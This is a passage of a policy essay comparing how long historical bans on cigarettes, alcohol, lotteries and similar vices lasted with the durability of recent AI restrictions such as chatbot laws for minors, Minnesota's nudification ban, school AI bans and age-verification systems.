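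Successes are harder to think of because people stop seeing them as moral campaigns. Many of the evangelical Protestants who campaigned for temperance before the Civil War also campaigned against slavery, and their opponents considered them fanatics on both subjects. Few people today would call the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, an attempt to legislate morality.

Whether a campaign seems to have failed or lasted can also depend on the year in which it is judged. The campaign against child labour looked like a failure in 1922, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal child labour law for the second time. The campaign against lotteries looked like a lasting success in 1960, when no legal lottery had operated in any state for more than sixty years. Both judgements would have proved wrong within twenty years.

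One remedy is to follow every law of a given kind, whether or not it lasted. The state cigarette bans suit this method because the list is short and complete, and many of their backers also supported Prohibition.

### The cigarette bans

Cigarettes became cheap in the 1880s, when manufacturers began rolling them by machine. Most Americans who used tobacco chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars, and some of them were among the cigarette's fiercest opponents. Thomas Edison smoked ten to twenty cigars a day but refused to hire cigarette smokers. Reformers believed cigarettes damaged health, but according to Cassandra Tate's *Antismoking Movement Before 1950*, they worried more that cigarettes led boys to drink, drugs and crime. In 1899 Lucy Page Gaston, who had worked for the WCTU, founded the Anti-Cigarette League. By 1901 it claimed 300,000 members, most of them schoolchildren.

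Fifteen states banned cigarettes between 1893 and 1921. All of them prohibited sales, and several also prohibited making cigarettes or giving them away. These are Tate's dates, except that Tate puts Nebraska's ban in 1909:

| State | Enacted | Ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (first ban) | 1893 | 1895 | 2 |
| North Dakota | 1895 | 1925 | 30 |
| Iowa | 1896 | 1921 | 25 |
| Tennessee | 1897 | 1919 | 22 |
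| Oklahoma | 1901 | 1919 | 18 |
| Indiana | 1905 | 1909 | 4 |
| Nebraska | 1905 | 1919 | 14 |
| Wisconsin | 1905 | 1915 | 10 |
| Arkansas | 1907 | 1921 | 14 |
| Illinois | 1907 | Struck down after six months | Under 1 |
| Washington (second ban) | 1907 | 1911 | 4 |
| Kansas | 1909 | 1927 | 18 |
| Minnesota | 1909 | 1913 | 4 |
| South Dakota | 1909 | 1917 | 8 |
| Idaho | 1921 | 1921 | Under 1 |
| Utah | 1921 | 1923 | 2 |

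History Nebraska, the state's historical society, dates the Nebraska law to 1905. Judge Sedgwick's opinion in *Alperson v. Whalen*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in October 1905, confirms this by citing the ban as a law of that year. John Alperson was in custody for giving cigarettes away.

Sources also disagree on how many states banned cigarettes. *Early Cigarette Prohibition During War and Peace* (Fung, Hoehn-Velasco and Pesko, 2025) counts sixteen. Tate lists fifteen states but sixteen bans, because Washington had two, which may explain the difference.

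The bans lasted a median of ten years, excluding Illinois, where a court ended the ban. Correcting Nebraska's date does not change the median, and neither do the other disputed dates. For example, the Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* dates Oklahoma's repeal to 1915 and Tennessee's to 1921. It also dates Washington's second ban to 1909, but the law appears in the state's 1907 session laws under the title *Cigarettes* (1907).

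The fifteen bans lasted a combined total of about 175 years, so states repealed nearly 9% of them a year. That is about the same rate as for the first state alcohol bans, and far higher than for laws in general. Still, seven of the fifteen lasted at least fourteen years, about as long as National Prohibition.

A ban can stay on the books longer than it is in effect. According to American Heritage's *Thank You For Not Smoking*, a federal court struck down Washington's first cigarette ban within months, while Illinois did not repeal its defunct law until 1967.

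### Why the states repealed them

Alston, Dupre and Nonnenmacher (2000), in *Social Reformers and Regulation*, found that reformers won bans where few people smoked or where no local jobs depended on cigarettes. Neither condition protected the bans once smoking spread, because the bans then bothered far more voters than they had in the 1890s. Americans bought about 2 billion cigarettes in 1901, almost 8 billion in 1910 and some 35 billion in 1917.

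Smokers also found the bans easy to evade. Some shops sold matches at ten cents or more and gave away cigarettes with them, so it mattered whether Nebraska could punish Alperson for a gift. Others sold papers and tobacco separately, or cigarettes wrapped in tobacco leaf instead of paper. Smokers could order by mail. In Kansas, merchants ignored the law and charged high prices, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Sinners and Saints*.

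History Nebraska presumes that the state's legislature repealed its cigarette ban because the ban did not work. But weak enforcement did not always lead to early repeal. North Dakota kept its ban for thirty years and Kansas for eighteen, though neither state ever seriously enforced it.

The First World War improved the cigarette's reputation. Congress ordered the War Department to include cigarettes in the rations of soldiers overseas. The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) and the Salvation Army, which had both campaigned against smoking, now helped supply the troops because they hoped cigarettes would distract them from drink and prostitutes. One YMCA report quoted a soldier who said the men could "keep sober a long time" if they had enough to smoke. Gaston called it folly to "dope up" soldiers and lost the leadership of the Anti-Cigarette League.

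After the First World War, veterans' organisations told legislators that cigarette bans were unpatriotic. Supporters of repeal in Kansas asked why cigarettes had been good enough for soldiers in France but not for the same men at home. These arguments help explain the repeals after 1918, but Washington, Indiana, Minnesota and Wisconsin had repealed their bans before the United States entered the war.

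Tate argues that states also wanted to replace the liquor revenue they had lost to Prohibition, and considers this more important than lobbying by tobacco companies. North Dakota, Iowa and Kansas introduced cigarette taxes and licence fees when they legalised sales. If Tate is right, Prohibition helped end the cigarette bans that many of its supporters had also backed. But Kansas had been dry since 1880 and North Dakota since 1889, so they had little or no liquor revenue to lose in 1920. They may simply have wanted the cigarette revenue that other states were already collecting.

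The bans also lost their most powerful supporters. In 1919, the WCTU decisively rejected a resolution supporting a constitutional amendment against tobacco, and pledged to use education instead of legislation. It accused the wets of spreading rumours of a tobacco ban to turn people against Prohibition. According to American Heritage, campaigners had also damaged their own case by blaming cigarettes for baldness, colour blindness and insanity, which drove many doctors to defend smoking.

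Utah's cigarette ban was the last to pass, and it ended because an official enforced it. The 1921 law prohibited selling or advertising cigarettes and smoking in certain enclosed public places, including restaurants. The police and the sheriff's office argued over who should enforce it, and neither did. The president of the Mormon church then urged members to elect officials who would, and Salt Lake County elected a sheriff who had promised to enforce it.

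On 20 February 1923, sheriff's deputies arrested three businessmen for smoking after lunch in a Salt Lake City café and marched them down Main Street to jail. One of them had recently run for the US Senate. Newspapers across the country mocked Utah, and local businesses feared that organisers would cancel conventions. Four days after the arrests, a crowd packed a theatre to condemn the "freak" law (Reeve 1995, *The Cigarette Ban of the 1920s Caused an Uproar*). Seventeen days after the arrests, the legislature legalised licensed cigarette sales to adults.

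One speaker at the theatre claimed that Utah's shops and bootleggers were selling more cigarettes than before the ban. Research by Fung and colleagues suggests that bans did reduce smoking, at least among the young. They used a study of US veterans from the 1950s to work out when the men had begun to smoke, then compared states that repealed a ban with other states, much as Jacks and colleagues compared cities after Prohibition. Repeal increased the number of men who started smoking before the ages of 20 and 25 by over 13%.

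Fung and colleagues also found that giving cigarettes to soldiers raised smoking and later deaths among men from states that still had bans when they enlisted. These results depend on veterans who were alive in the 1950s and on what happened to them decades before the study. Still, they suggest that cigarette bans, like Prohibition, had some effect but lost support anyway.

### Why age limits survived

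By the end of the 1920s, only the tobacco laws protecting minors were left. In 1895, North Dakota had banned all cigarette sales and had also banned selling tobacco to anyone under seventeen (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *Penalty for Selling Cigarettes*). The state dropped the general ban in 1925, but like almost every other state, it still had an age limit in 1940.

Age limits on tobacco lasted even though many people broke them. The *Los Angeles Times* complained in 1900 that almost every tobacconist in the city broke the law "at least a dozen times a day". Apollonio and Glantz (2016), who quote the complaint in *Minimum Ages of Legal Access for Tobacco in the United States*, found that lax enforcement led states to make these laws stricter. California raised its age limit from 16 to 18 in 1911 and stopped accepting notes from parents, because boys were forging them. In New York,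 the WCTU responded to evasion by getting the state to punish the boys as well as the shopkeepers. When adults evaded a ban, by contrast, their evasion became an argument for repealing it.

The age limits later weakened, however. By 1920 at least fourteen states had set the limit at 21. Between 1954 and 1963 ten states lowered it from 21, nine of them to 18 and Utah to 19. Six states had no limit for a time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s, but all six later restored one.

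Apollonio and Glantz use tobacco companies' internal documents to attribute the reductions to the companies' lobbying. This evidence is strongest for the later period. In 1969 American Tobacco's lobbyists did not oppose laws against selling to people under 18, but they fought attempts to restore a limit of 21. Philip Morris warned in a 1986 plan that a limit of 21 "could gut our key young adult market". It also knew that most people wanted some limit, because 69% of respondents in its 1968 survey had said that states should strictly enforce one. The companies therefore tried to keep the age limit low rather than abolish it. Congress raised the limit to 21 nationwide in December 2019 (Truth Initiative, *Tobacco use in Nebraska 2021*, 2021).

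### Evidence or narrower aims?

Three large studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. Cigarette advertisements disappeared from American radio and television in 1971. Laws against smoking at work covered 3% of Americans in 2000 and 54% in 2009. These restrictions have lasted much better than the early bans, but they also have much stronger evidence behind them and let adults go on buying cigarettes.

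Utah and Nebraska both considered narrow limits on smoking before there was modern research on second-hand smoke, and again afterwards. When Utah's legislators debated the 1923 repeal, one proposed separate smoking and non-smoking sections in restaurants. Another replied that a Salt Lake City restaurant had tried this and had yet to serve a meal in the non-smoking room, and the proposal failed. Utah's new law against smoking in public places took effect in 1995, after the research, and Reeve reports that hardly anyone dared to call it a freak.

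In 1919 Nebraska replaced its cigarette ban with narrower laws against smoking in public eating places and advertising cigarettes. The restaurant law had evidently lapsed by 2005, when a statewide ban on public smoking fell two votes short. Nebraska has since banned smoking in restaurants, bars and workplaces. Narrow scope was therefore not enough to preserve a rule about restaurants in the 1920s, although it seems to have been enough to preserve age limits.

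Strong evidence does not always make a restriction last either. A New Zealand law of 2022 would have banned tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards, cut the number of shops selling tobacco from 6,000 to 600 and removed 95% of the nicotine from cigarettes. Parliament repealed it on 28 February 2024 (RNZ, *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government*, 2024). The new finance minister had admitted that tobacco taxes would help pay for promised tax cuts (Canty and Hefler, *Thank you for smoking*, 2023). The repeal came before the sales ban took effect, so nobody had a chance to get used to it.

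The United Kingdom adopted a similar ban in April 2026, covering everyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the WHO's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*. The Maldives passed one in May 2025, according to the University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act*. Both bans are too new to count as lasting.

Evidence probably helped modern tobacco control partly by supporting narrower aims. Once research had shown that second-hand smoke was dangerous, governments could justify a ban on smoking in bars as protection for the staff, who had not chosen to smoke. Evidence also helped reduce the share of American adults who smoked, and so had a reason to object, from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Because sales stayed legal, governments could keep taxing cigarettes while discouraging smoking.

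### Campaigns beyond tobacco

Federal narcotics law is the best example of a lasting ban on pleasurable substances. The Harrison Act of 1914 required sellers of opiates and cocaine to register and pay a tax, and the courts soon interpreted it as stopping doctors from supplying addicts merely to maintain their habit. In 1970 Congress replaced it with the broader Controlled Substances Act, which is still in force. People have evaded these laws on a huge scale for over a century, but heroin and cocaine have always had far fewer users than alcohol, and patients can get many opiates by prescription. The law has weakened most for cannabis, the drug with the most users, which about half the states have legalised for adults since 2012. Loosening can also be reversed, as in Oregon, where voters removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug in 2020 and the legislature restored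 them in 2024 after complaints about public drug use and overdoses.

The Comstock Act of 1873, named after the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock, banned mailing obscene material, contraceptives and anything meant for abortion. The ban on contraceptives weakened because contraception became common and respectable. A federal appeals court let doctors import contraceptives in 1936, and Congress removed them from the law in 1971. Courts also narrowed the definition of obscenity from the 1950s onwards. But Congress never repealed the ban on mailing abortion materials. It went unenforced after the Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion in 1973. When the Court withdrew that right in 2022, opponents of abortion called on the government to enforce the ban against abortion pills. A restriction that has lost its effect can therefore become important again if it was never repealed.

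Congress passed the Mann Act in 1910, amid fears that criminals were forcing young women into prostitution. It banned taking a woman across a state line for prostitution or "any other immoral purpose". In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld its use against men who had travelled with willing lovers. Prosecutors later lost interest in such cases as attitudes to sex outside marriage changed, and in 1986 Congress limited the act to prostitution and other sexual acts that are themselves crimes. Prosecutors still use it, including against people who transport minors for sex. If Congress had kept the original wording, judges and prosecutors would probably have stopped using much of it.

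Lottery bans lasted much longer than alcohol bans but ended for a similar reason, the need for public revenue. Most states had outlawed lotteries by the Civil War, after a series of frauds. The Louisiana Lottery then sold tickets across the country until Congress barred lotteries from the mail in 1890 and banned interstate traffic in tickets in 1895. No state had a legal lottery again until New Hampshire started one in 1964 to raise money for schools without a new tax. Other states copied it, partly because their residents were already buying tickets across the border, and 45 states now run lotteries. States generally still ban private lotteries but exempt their own, much as some of them took over the sale of liquor after 1933.

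Of these cases, the Hollywood Production Code is the closest to a restriction that an AI company sets on its own product, because the industry imposed it on itself. The major film studios adopted the code in 1930 to avoid government censorship. It restricted sex, crime and disrespect for religion on screen. The studios largely ignored it until 1934, when Catholic leaders threatened a boycott and the studios agreed to fine any member that released a film without a seal of approval. The rule worked because the same studios owned the most important cinemas. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against that arrangement, and the studios had to sell their cinemas. Television then took much of their audience, and foreign films showed what the code forbade. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal and made a profit. In 1968, after 34 years of effective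 enforcement, the industry replaced the code with ratings based on the viewer's age, which kept restrictions only for minors.

Campaigners against child labour lost repeatedly before they won. Congress banned goods made by children from interstate commerce in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1918. It also struck down a tax on employers of children in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but only 28 states ratified it. Congress restricted child labour again in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, and the Court upheld the act in 1941. The Depression turned voters against Prohibition but helped this campaign, because adults who needed work did not want to compete with children. By then, children also spent much of the day in school. Some states have relaxed their rules in recent years, and farms have always had wide exemptions, but no major party proposes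 to bring back child labour in mills.

Abolition succeeded against the largest economic interest that any of these campaigns faced. In 1860, American slaveholders valued the people they enslaved at billions of dollars. After a civil war, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery without compensating them. Britain had ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s by paying slaveholders £20 million. Southern states evaded the American amendment for decades, especially through its exception for punishing crime, which let them lease convicts to private employers. But this evasion never led to repeal. The people the amendment freed became citizens with a direct interest in keeping it, although Southern states soon prevented most of them from voting.

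Several foreign alcohol bans resemble the American one. Finland banned alcohol in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1932, after widespread smuggling and a referendum in which about 70% voted to end it. Norway's voters approved a ban on spirits in 1919 and rejected it in 1926, after wine-exporting countries had threatened Norway's fish exports. Iceland's ban took effect in 1915, but the country readmitted wine in 1922 after Spain made the same threat. It legalised spirits in 1935 but kept strong beer illegal until 1989, perhaps the clearest sign that part of a moral ban can outlive the reasons for the whole. These cases are a selection, however, and other bans have lasted. Saudi Arabia has banned alcohol since 1952, and the Indian state of Gujarat has been dry since its creation in 1960.

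### What the survivors have in common

Most of the restrictions that lasted protect minors or other people who have not consented to the harm. Age limits on tobacco, child labour laws, abolition and indoor smoking bans all do this, and the Mann Act came closer to doing it after Congress narrowed it. Prohibition's supporters also wanted to protect victims, the wives and children of drunkards, but the Volstead Act also banned selling beer to men who harmed nobody. Drinking has a victim only some of the time, unlike child labour in a cotton mill, which always harms the child. This distinction may matter for AI, where several rules on companion chatbots apply only to minors.

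Bans also seem to last longer when the banned product has few users and that number stays small. Heroin never became as popular as alcohol, and its ban survived. Several states banned cigarettes before they became popular and later repealed those bans. In 1896, few Iowans had any reason to oppose their state's cigarette ban. To judge how long it would last, a forecaster would have needed to predict how many of them would smoke in 1921.

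Lost revenue weakened the bans on liquor, lotteries and probably cigarettes, and it contributed to New Zealand's repeal. Abolition is the major exception, because it lasted even though slaveholders lost far more than any brewer did. But it required a war, so it gives supporters of an ordinary restriction little reason to expect theirs to last if it threatens a profitable trade.

The effect of narrow scope is harder to assess because legislators often narrow a rule to save it. The Mann Act survived partly because Congress changed it, and the Production Code became a system of age ratings. Counting these as survivors makes narrow rules look durable, even though the original, broader restrictions had largely failed. The assessment also depends on how much of a rule must remain for it to count as the same rule.

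About a dozen campaigns are too few to show how much each feature matters. The five features (protection of minors, identifiable victims, narrow scope, few users and no lost revenue) can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The features also tend to occur together. An age limit on tobacco protects minors, doesn't affect most customers and loses the state little tax revenue, and any of these could explain why it lasts.

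The cases are also not independent. The cigarette bans and Prohibition had supporters in common and coincided with the same war, in the same decade, so fifteen repeals of cigarette bans are much weaker evidence than fifteen unrelated repeals would be. Anyone who knows which laws survived can also find something they have in common. The strongest comparison is within tobacco, because the same states, facing the same companies in the same years, repealed their bans for adults but kept a limit for children.

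## Which restrictions on AI have held so far, and how they are evaded

Most of the tobacco rules that lasted protected minors, and American legislators have also begun their AI restrictions with minors. These laws are too new to compare with cigarette bans that stood for ten or twenty years, and the strictest takes effect only in January 2027. So far, an AI restriction can have survived at most a lawsuit, an attempt to relax it, or a few months of attempts to evade it.

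### Companion chatbots and minors

New York has two laws on companion chatbots. The first, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to have a safety protocol for users in crisis, as Flack Broadcasting reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will bar companies from offering "unsafe" features to anyone under 18. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve. With minors, a chatbot may not:

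- suggest that it is human, alive or has emotions, or deceive them about being a machine
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- offer personal opinions, emotional appeals or flattery, or ask about the user's feelings unprompted
- draw on health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
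- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or produce sexually explicit material
- encourage the user to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid professional help
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules.

The remaining item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship.

The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts to the user, including ChatGPT, even if it isn't sold as a companion. Customer-service bots and research or technical assistants are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of "vague language" and said the law could cut children off from tutoring and homework help, according to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit,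 similarly told the Associated Press that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. Companies will have to verify that a user is an adult, without relying on the user's word, before offering the listed features. They must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that requires no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. A company that finds this too expensive could remove the features for everyone, and the rule for minors would then restrict adults too.

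The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, worked on it with the attorney general and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and drew on current research into AI companions (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). Hochul had broader reasons, objecting to chatbots "encouraging self-harm or pretending to be their friend or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). Her objection to simulated friendship could be a moral conviction as well as a claim about harm.

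A few weeks earlier, on 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, nevertheless supported the law. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

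In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the law describe what it requires. Companies must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing it, submit to independent audits and tell a parent if a child seems about to self-harm. By default, a child's account has time limits, no notifications and a limited memory, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and several other kinds of output.

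New York bans its listed features for minors, while California leaves some of the choice to parents and asks for reasonable measures on the rest. California's rule may therefore annoy fewer families, but more people can enforce it, because families can sue over some violations. The two states also check ages differently. California relies on a signal from the phone or computer, based on the age entered during account setup. A child will pass as an adult if a parent enters the wrong age or the child sets up the device alone.

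California has been moving towards stricter rules. A 2025 law, SB 243, made companies tell minors that they were talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and stop chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that year but promised to work on another. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, but they paused it after child-safety groups objected that the legislature should decide, according to the committee.

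New York's legislators also passed a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled toys in June 2026, to give a task force time to study how such toys affect children's development. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* notes that Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the session's bills. Unlike the laws on chatbots, the moratorium would expire unless legislators renewed it.

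### Sexual images of real people

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 with only two votes against it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, whether the images come from a camera or an AI program. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a request. This includes deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). The FTC enforces the duty and takes complaints about platforms that miss the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). When the duty took effect, the agency wrote to a dozen websites urging them to comply.

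The federal act applies once somebody publishes an image. Minnesota went further and banned the tools. Its law, enacted on 7 May 2026, forbids website operators and software developers to let users alter a photo of an identifiable person to realistically show an intimate body part that the original did not, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. One of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the law.

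Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Fortune (2026) called the suit a potential test of how far states can regulate AI. xAI argues that the law restricts protected expression, covers some images made with consent, and punishes companies for what their users do even when the companies have safeguards.

A federal judge twice refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. In the second ruling, on 4 September, the judge found that the balance of harms favoured the state and that xAI's delay of nearly three months suggested it was in no great danger. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office celebrated that ruling in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Four weeks later, on 2 October, the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit suspended enforcement while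 xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

In February the same appeals court had let Minnesota keep enforcing another law, a 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections, partly because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Neither order decided whether either law is constitutional. Still, the nudification ban did not stay in force despite near-unanimous support in the legislature, and any state that copies it faces the same risk.

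Minnesota's ban on AI nudification changed Grok while the ban was in force. xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in the state, and it reported blocking or filtering over 10% more image-editing prompts from there, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Both claims come from the company, and neither shows how many people in Minnesota switched to another tool.

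xAI's own rules also forbid nudifying real people. They did not prevent what happened after Grok gained a new image-editing feature. By an estimate that the attorney general's office quotes, Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Sexualized images are a broader category than nude ones, so not all of these would have broken the Minnesota law. But the estimate suggests that a company rule means little if the company's own software will carry out the forbidden request.

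### Free speech and federal pressure

Lawsuits over laws on AI companions would raise a harder constitutional question than lawsuits over pornography laws. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because states may keep material that is obscene for minors away from them, but flattery and simulated friendship aren't obscene. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, ruling that children have free-speech rights too and that states cannot invent new categories of forbidden speech for them.

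A company would also have to persuade judges that what a chatbot writes is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. If other judges rule the same way, states could regulate chatbots much as they regulate unsafe toys.

NetChoice, which represents internet companies, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a related law that requires state-written warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as forced speech. That argument applies better to a required message than to a ban on features. New York's companion law also has a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

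The federal government has put pressure on state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress, using an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some federal funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one proposed that Congress leave child-safety laws alone.

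The pressure has not stopped New York or California. A week after the order, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. They needed no new AI statute, so overriding state AI laws would not remove every state restriction on chatbots.

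### School bans, old and new

The two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Schools enforce these rules themselves, and they can block websites on their own networks and devices but not on a phone at home.

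New York City's school district first restricted AI in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks weeks after the chatbot's release, citing concerns about learning and accuracy. It dropped the policy that May, when the schools chancellor called it a product of "knee-jerk fear". The ban returned in another form three years later, much as Alabama and Iowa had brought back prohibition laws they had dropped. The district's leaders were able to lift the first ban on their own, and they could do the same with the new one.

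### OpenAI's plan for adult erotica

OpenAI nearly dropped a self-imposed restriction on explicit sexual material, which ChatGPT had generally refused to write. On 14 October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that from December OpenAI would allow more, including erotica for verified adults. He said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about users' mental health, but now had better tools for dealing with those risks and wanted to treat adults like adults. After a day of criticism, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films.

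OpenAI did not release its "adult mode" in December 2025 as planned. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that month that the company expected to release it in the first quarter of 2026 but first wanted to get better at recognising teenagers. In early March the company postponed it again, without a new date, and said it was concentrating on work that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

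Press reports gave several reasons. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being had objected in January, and one warned that ChatGPT might become a sexual companion that encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Financial Times described doubts among staff and investors, and a wider effort to drop side projects and focus on the main products. OpenAI also wanted more research on how sexual conversations and emotional attachment affect people over time.

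Much of this came from unnamed insiders, so it is hard to say which reason was decisive, but none of the reported reasons was that erotica for adults is wrong in itself. The restriction survived even though the chief executive wanted to relax it and the company expected people to use the new feature. Fear of harming minors and vulnerable users protected it, as did the fact that keeping it required no work.

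OpenAI's restriction on sexual conversation held only on its own product, much as one business might refuse to sell alcohol in a county where others sold it. Since July 2025, xAI had offered a flirtatious animated companion that would undress to lingerie. Adults who wanted sexual conversation with a chatbot could also use many smaller services, or download a model and run it themselves.

### Replika takes a feature away

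Replika, a companion app made by the company Luka, had earlier tried to take erotic role-play away from adults who were already paying users and had access to it. In early February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data because the app posed a risk to minors and emotionally fragile people and did not check ages. Within days, users in Italy and elsewhere found that their companions rejected sexual advances.

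Many users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and moderators of the app's largest online forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February. The full restriction had lasted about seven weeks before this narrower one replaced it. Luka later released a separate app for romance, and in 2025 the Italian authority fined it €5 million over its handling of data and lack of age checks.

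The two restrictions may have fared so differently because Replika's users were defending a feature they had paid for and used daily, while OpenAI's users had only been promised one. Replika also depended more on the feature, because romance was one of the main reasons people subscribed. Erotica would have been a small addition to an OpenAI product that people mostly used for other things.

### An order that lasted nineteen days

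One severe restriction on AI, which had nothing to do with morals, lasted less than three weeks. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this order and the government's other interventions amount to a licensing system in practice, although the official framework is voluntary.

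For nineteen days, the order was more effective than most of the rules described above. Anthropic controlled the computers that ran the models, so withdrawing the models cut off every ordinary customer. Because no legislature had passed the order, it could end without a legislative repeal. Restrictions that an official can impose quickly can also end quickly, even when they work well.

### How well age checks work

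Laws that protect minors depend on knowing who is a minor. Asking users their age is the simplest method and the easiest to evade. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account registered with an adult's age. New York's refusal to accept users' word that they are adults is a response to this problem.

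Age prediction is meant to keep users from lying about their age without making everyone show identification. OpenAI's system, which it extended to most ChatGPT users in January 2026, estimates age from signs such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use it. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document.

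The Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's age check misclassified 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who, according to the newspaper, use ChatGPT each week. The figure measures the check's errors rather than deliberate evasion, since minors can be misclassified without trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

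Letting fewer minors pass as adults usually means mistaking more adults for minors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 100 minors and 900 adults. If it takes 12% of the minors for adults and 5% of the adults for minors, 12 minors get the adult version and 45 adults have to prove their age. A stricter setting might let only 4 minors through but make 15% of adults, or 135 people, send in a selfie. The burden of protecting minors then falls mostly on adults, who can vote and switch to another service.

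A correct age check protects teenagers only if the chatbot then follows its own rules. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. The group ran the tests before OpenAI introduced age prediction and used the interface for software developers, which may have fewer safeguards than the app teenagers use. It chose prompts likely to expose failures, so the figure does not mean that half of teenagers' conversations contain harmful advice.

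### What people did when access was blocked

Laws on pornography provide better data on deliberate evasion, because about half of American states have begun requiring age checks since 2023. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, blocked all visitors in most of these states. In Louisiana, where it did check ages, its owner said that traffic fell by about 80%. Minors cannot account for a drop that large, so many adults evidently went to another site rather than show identification.

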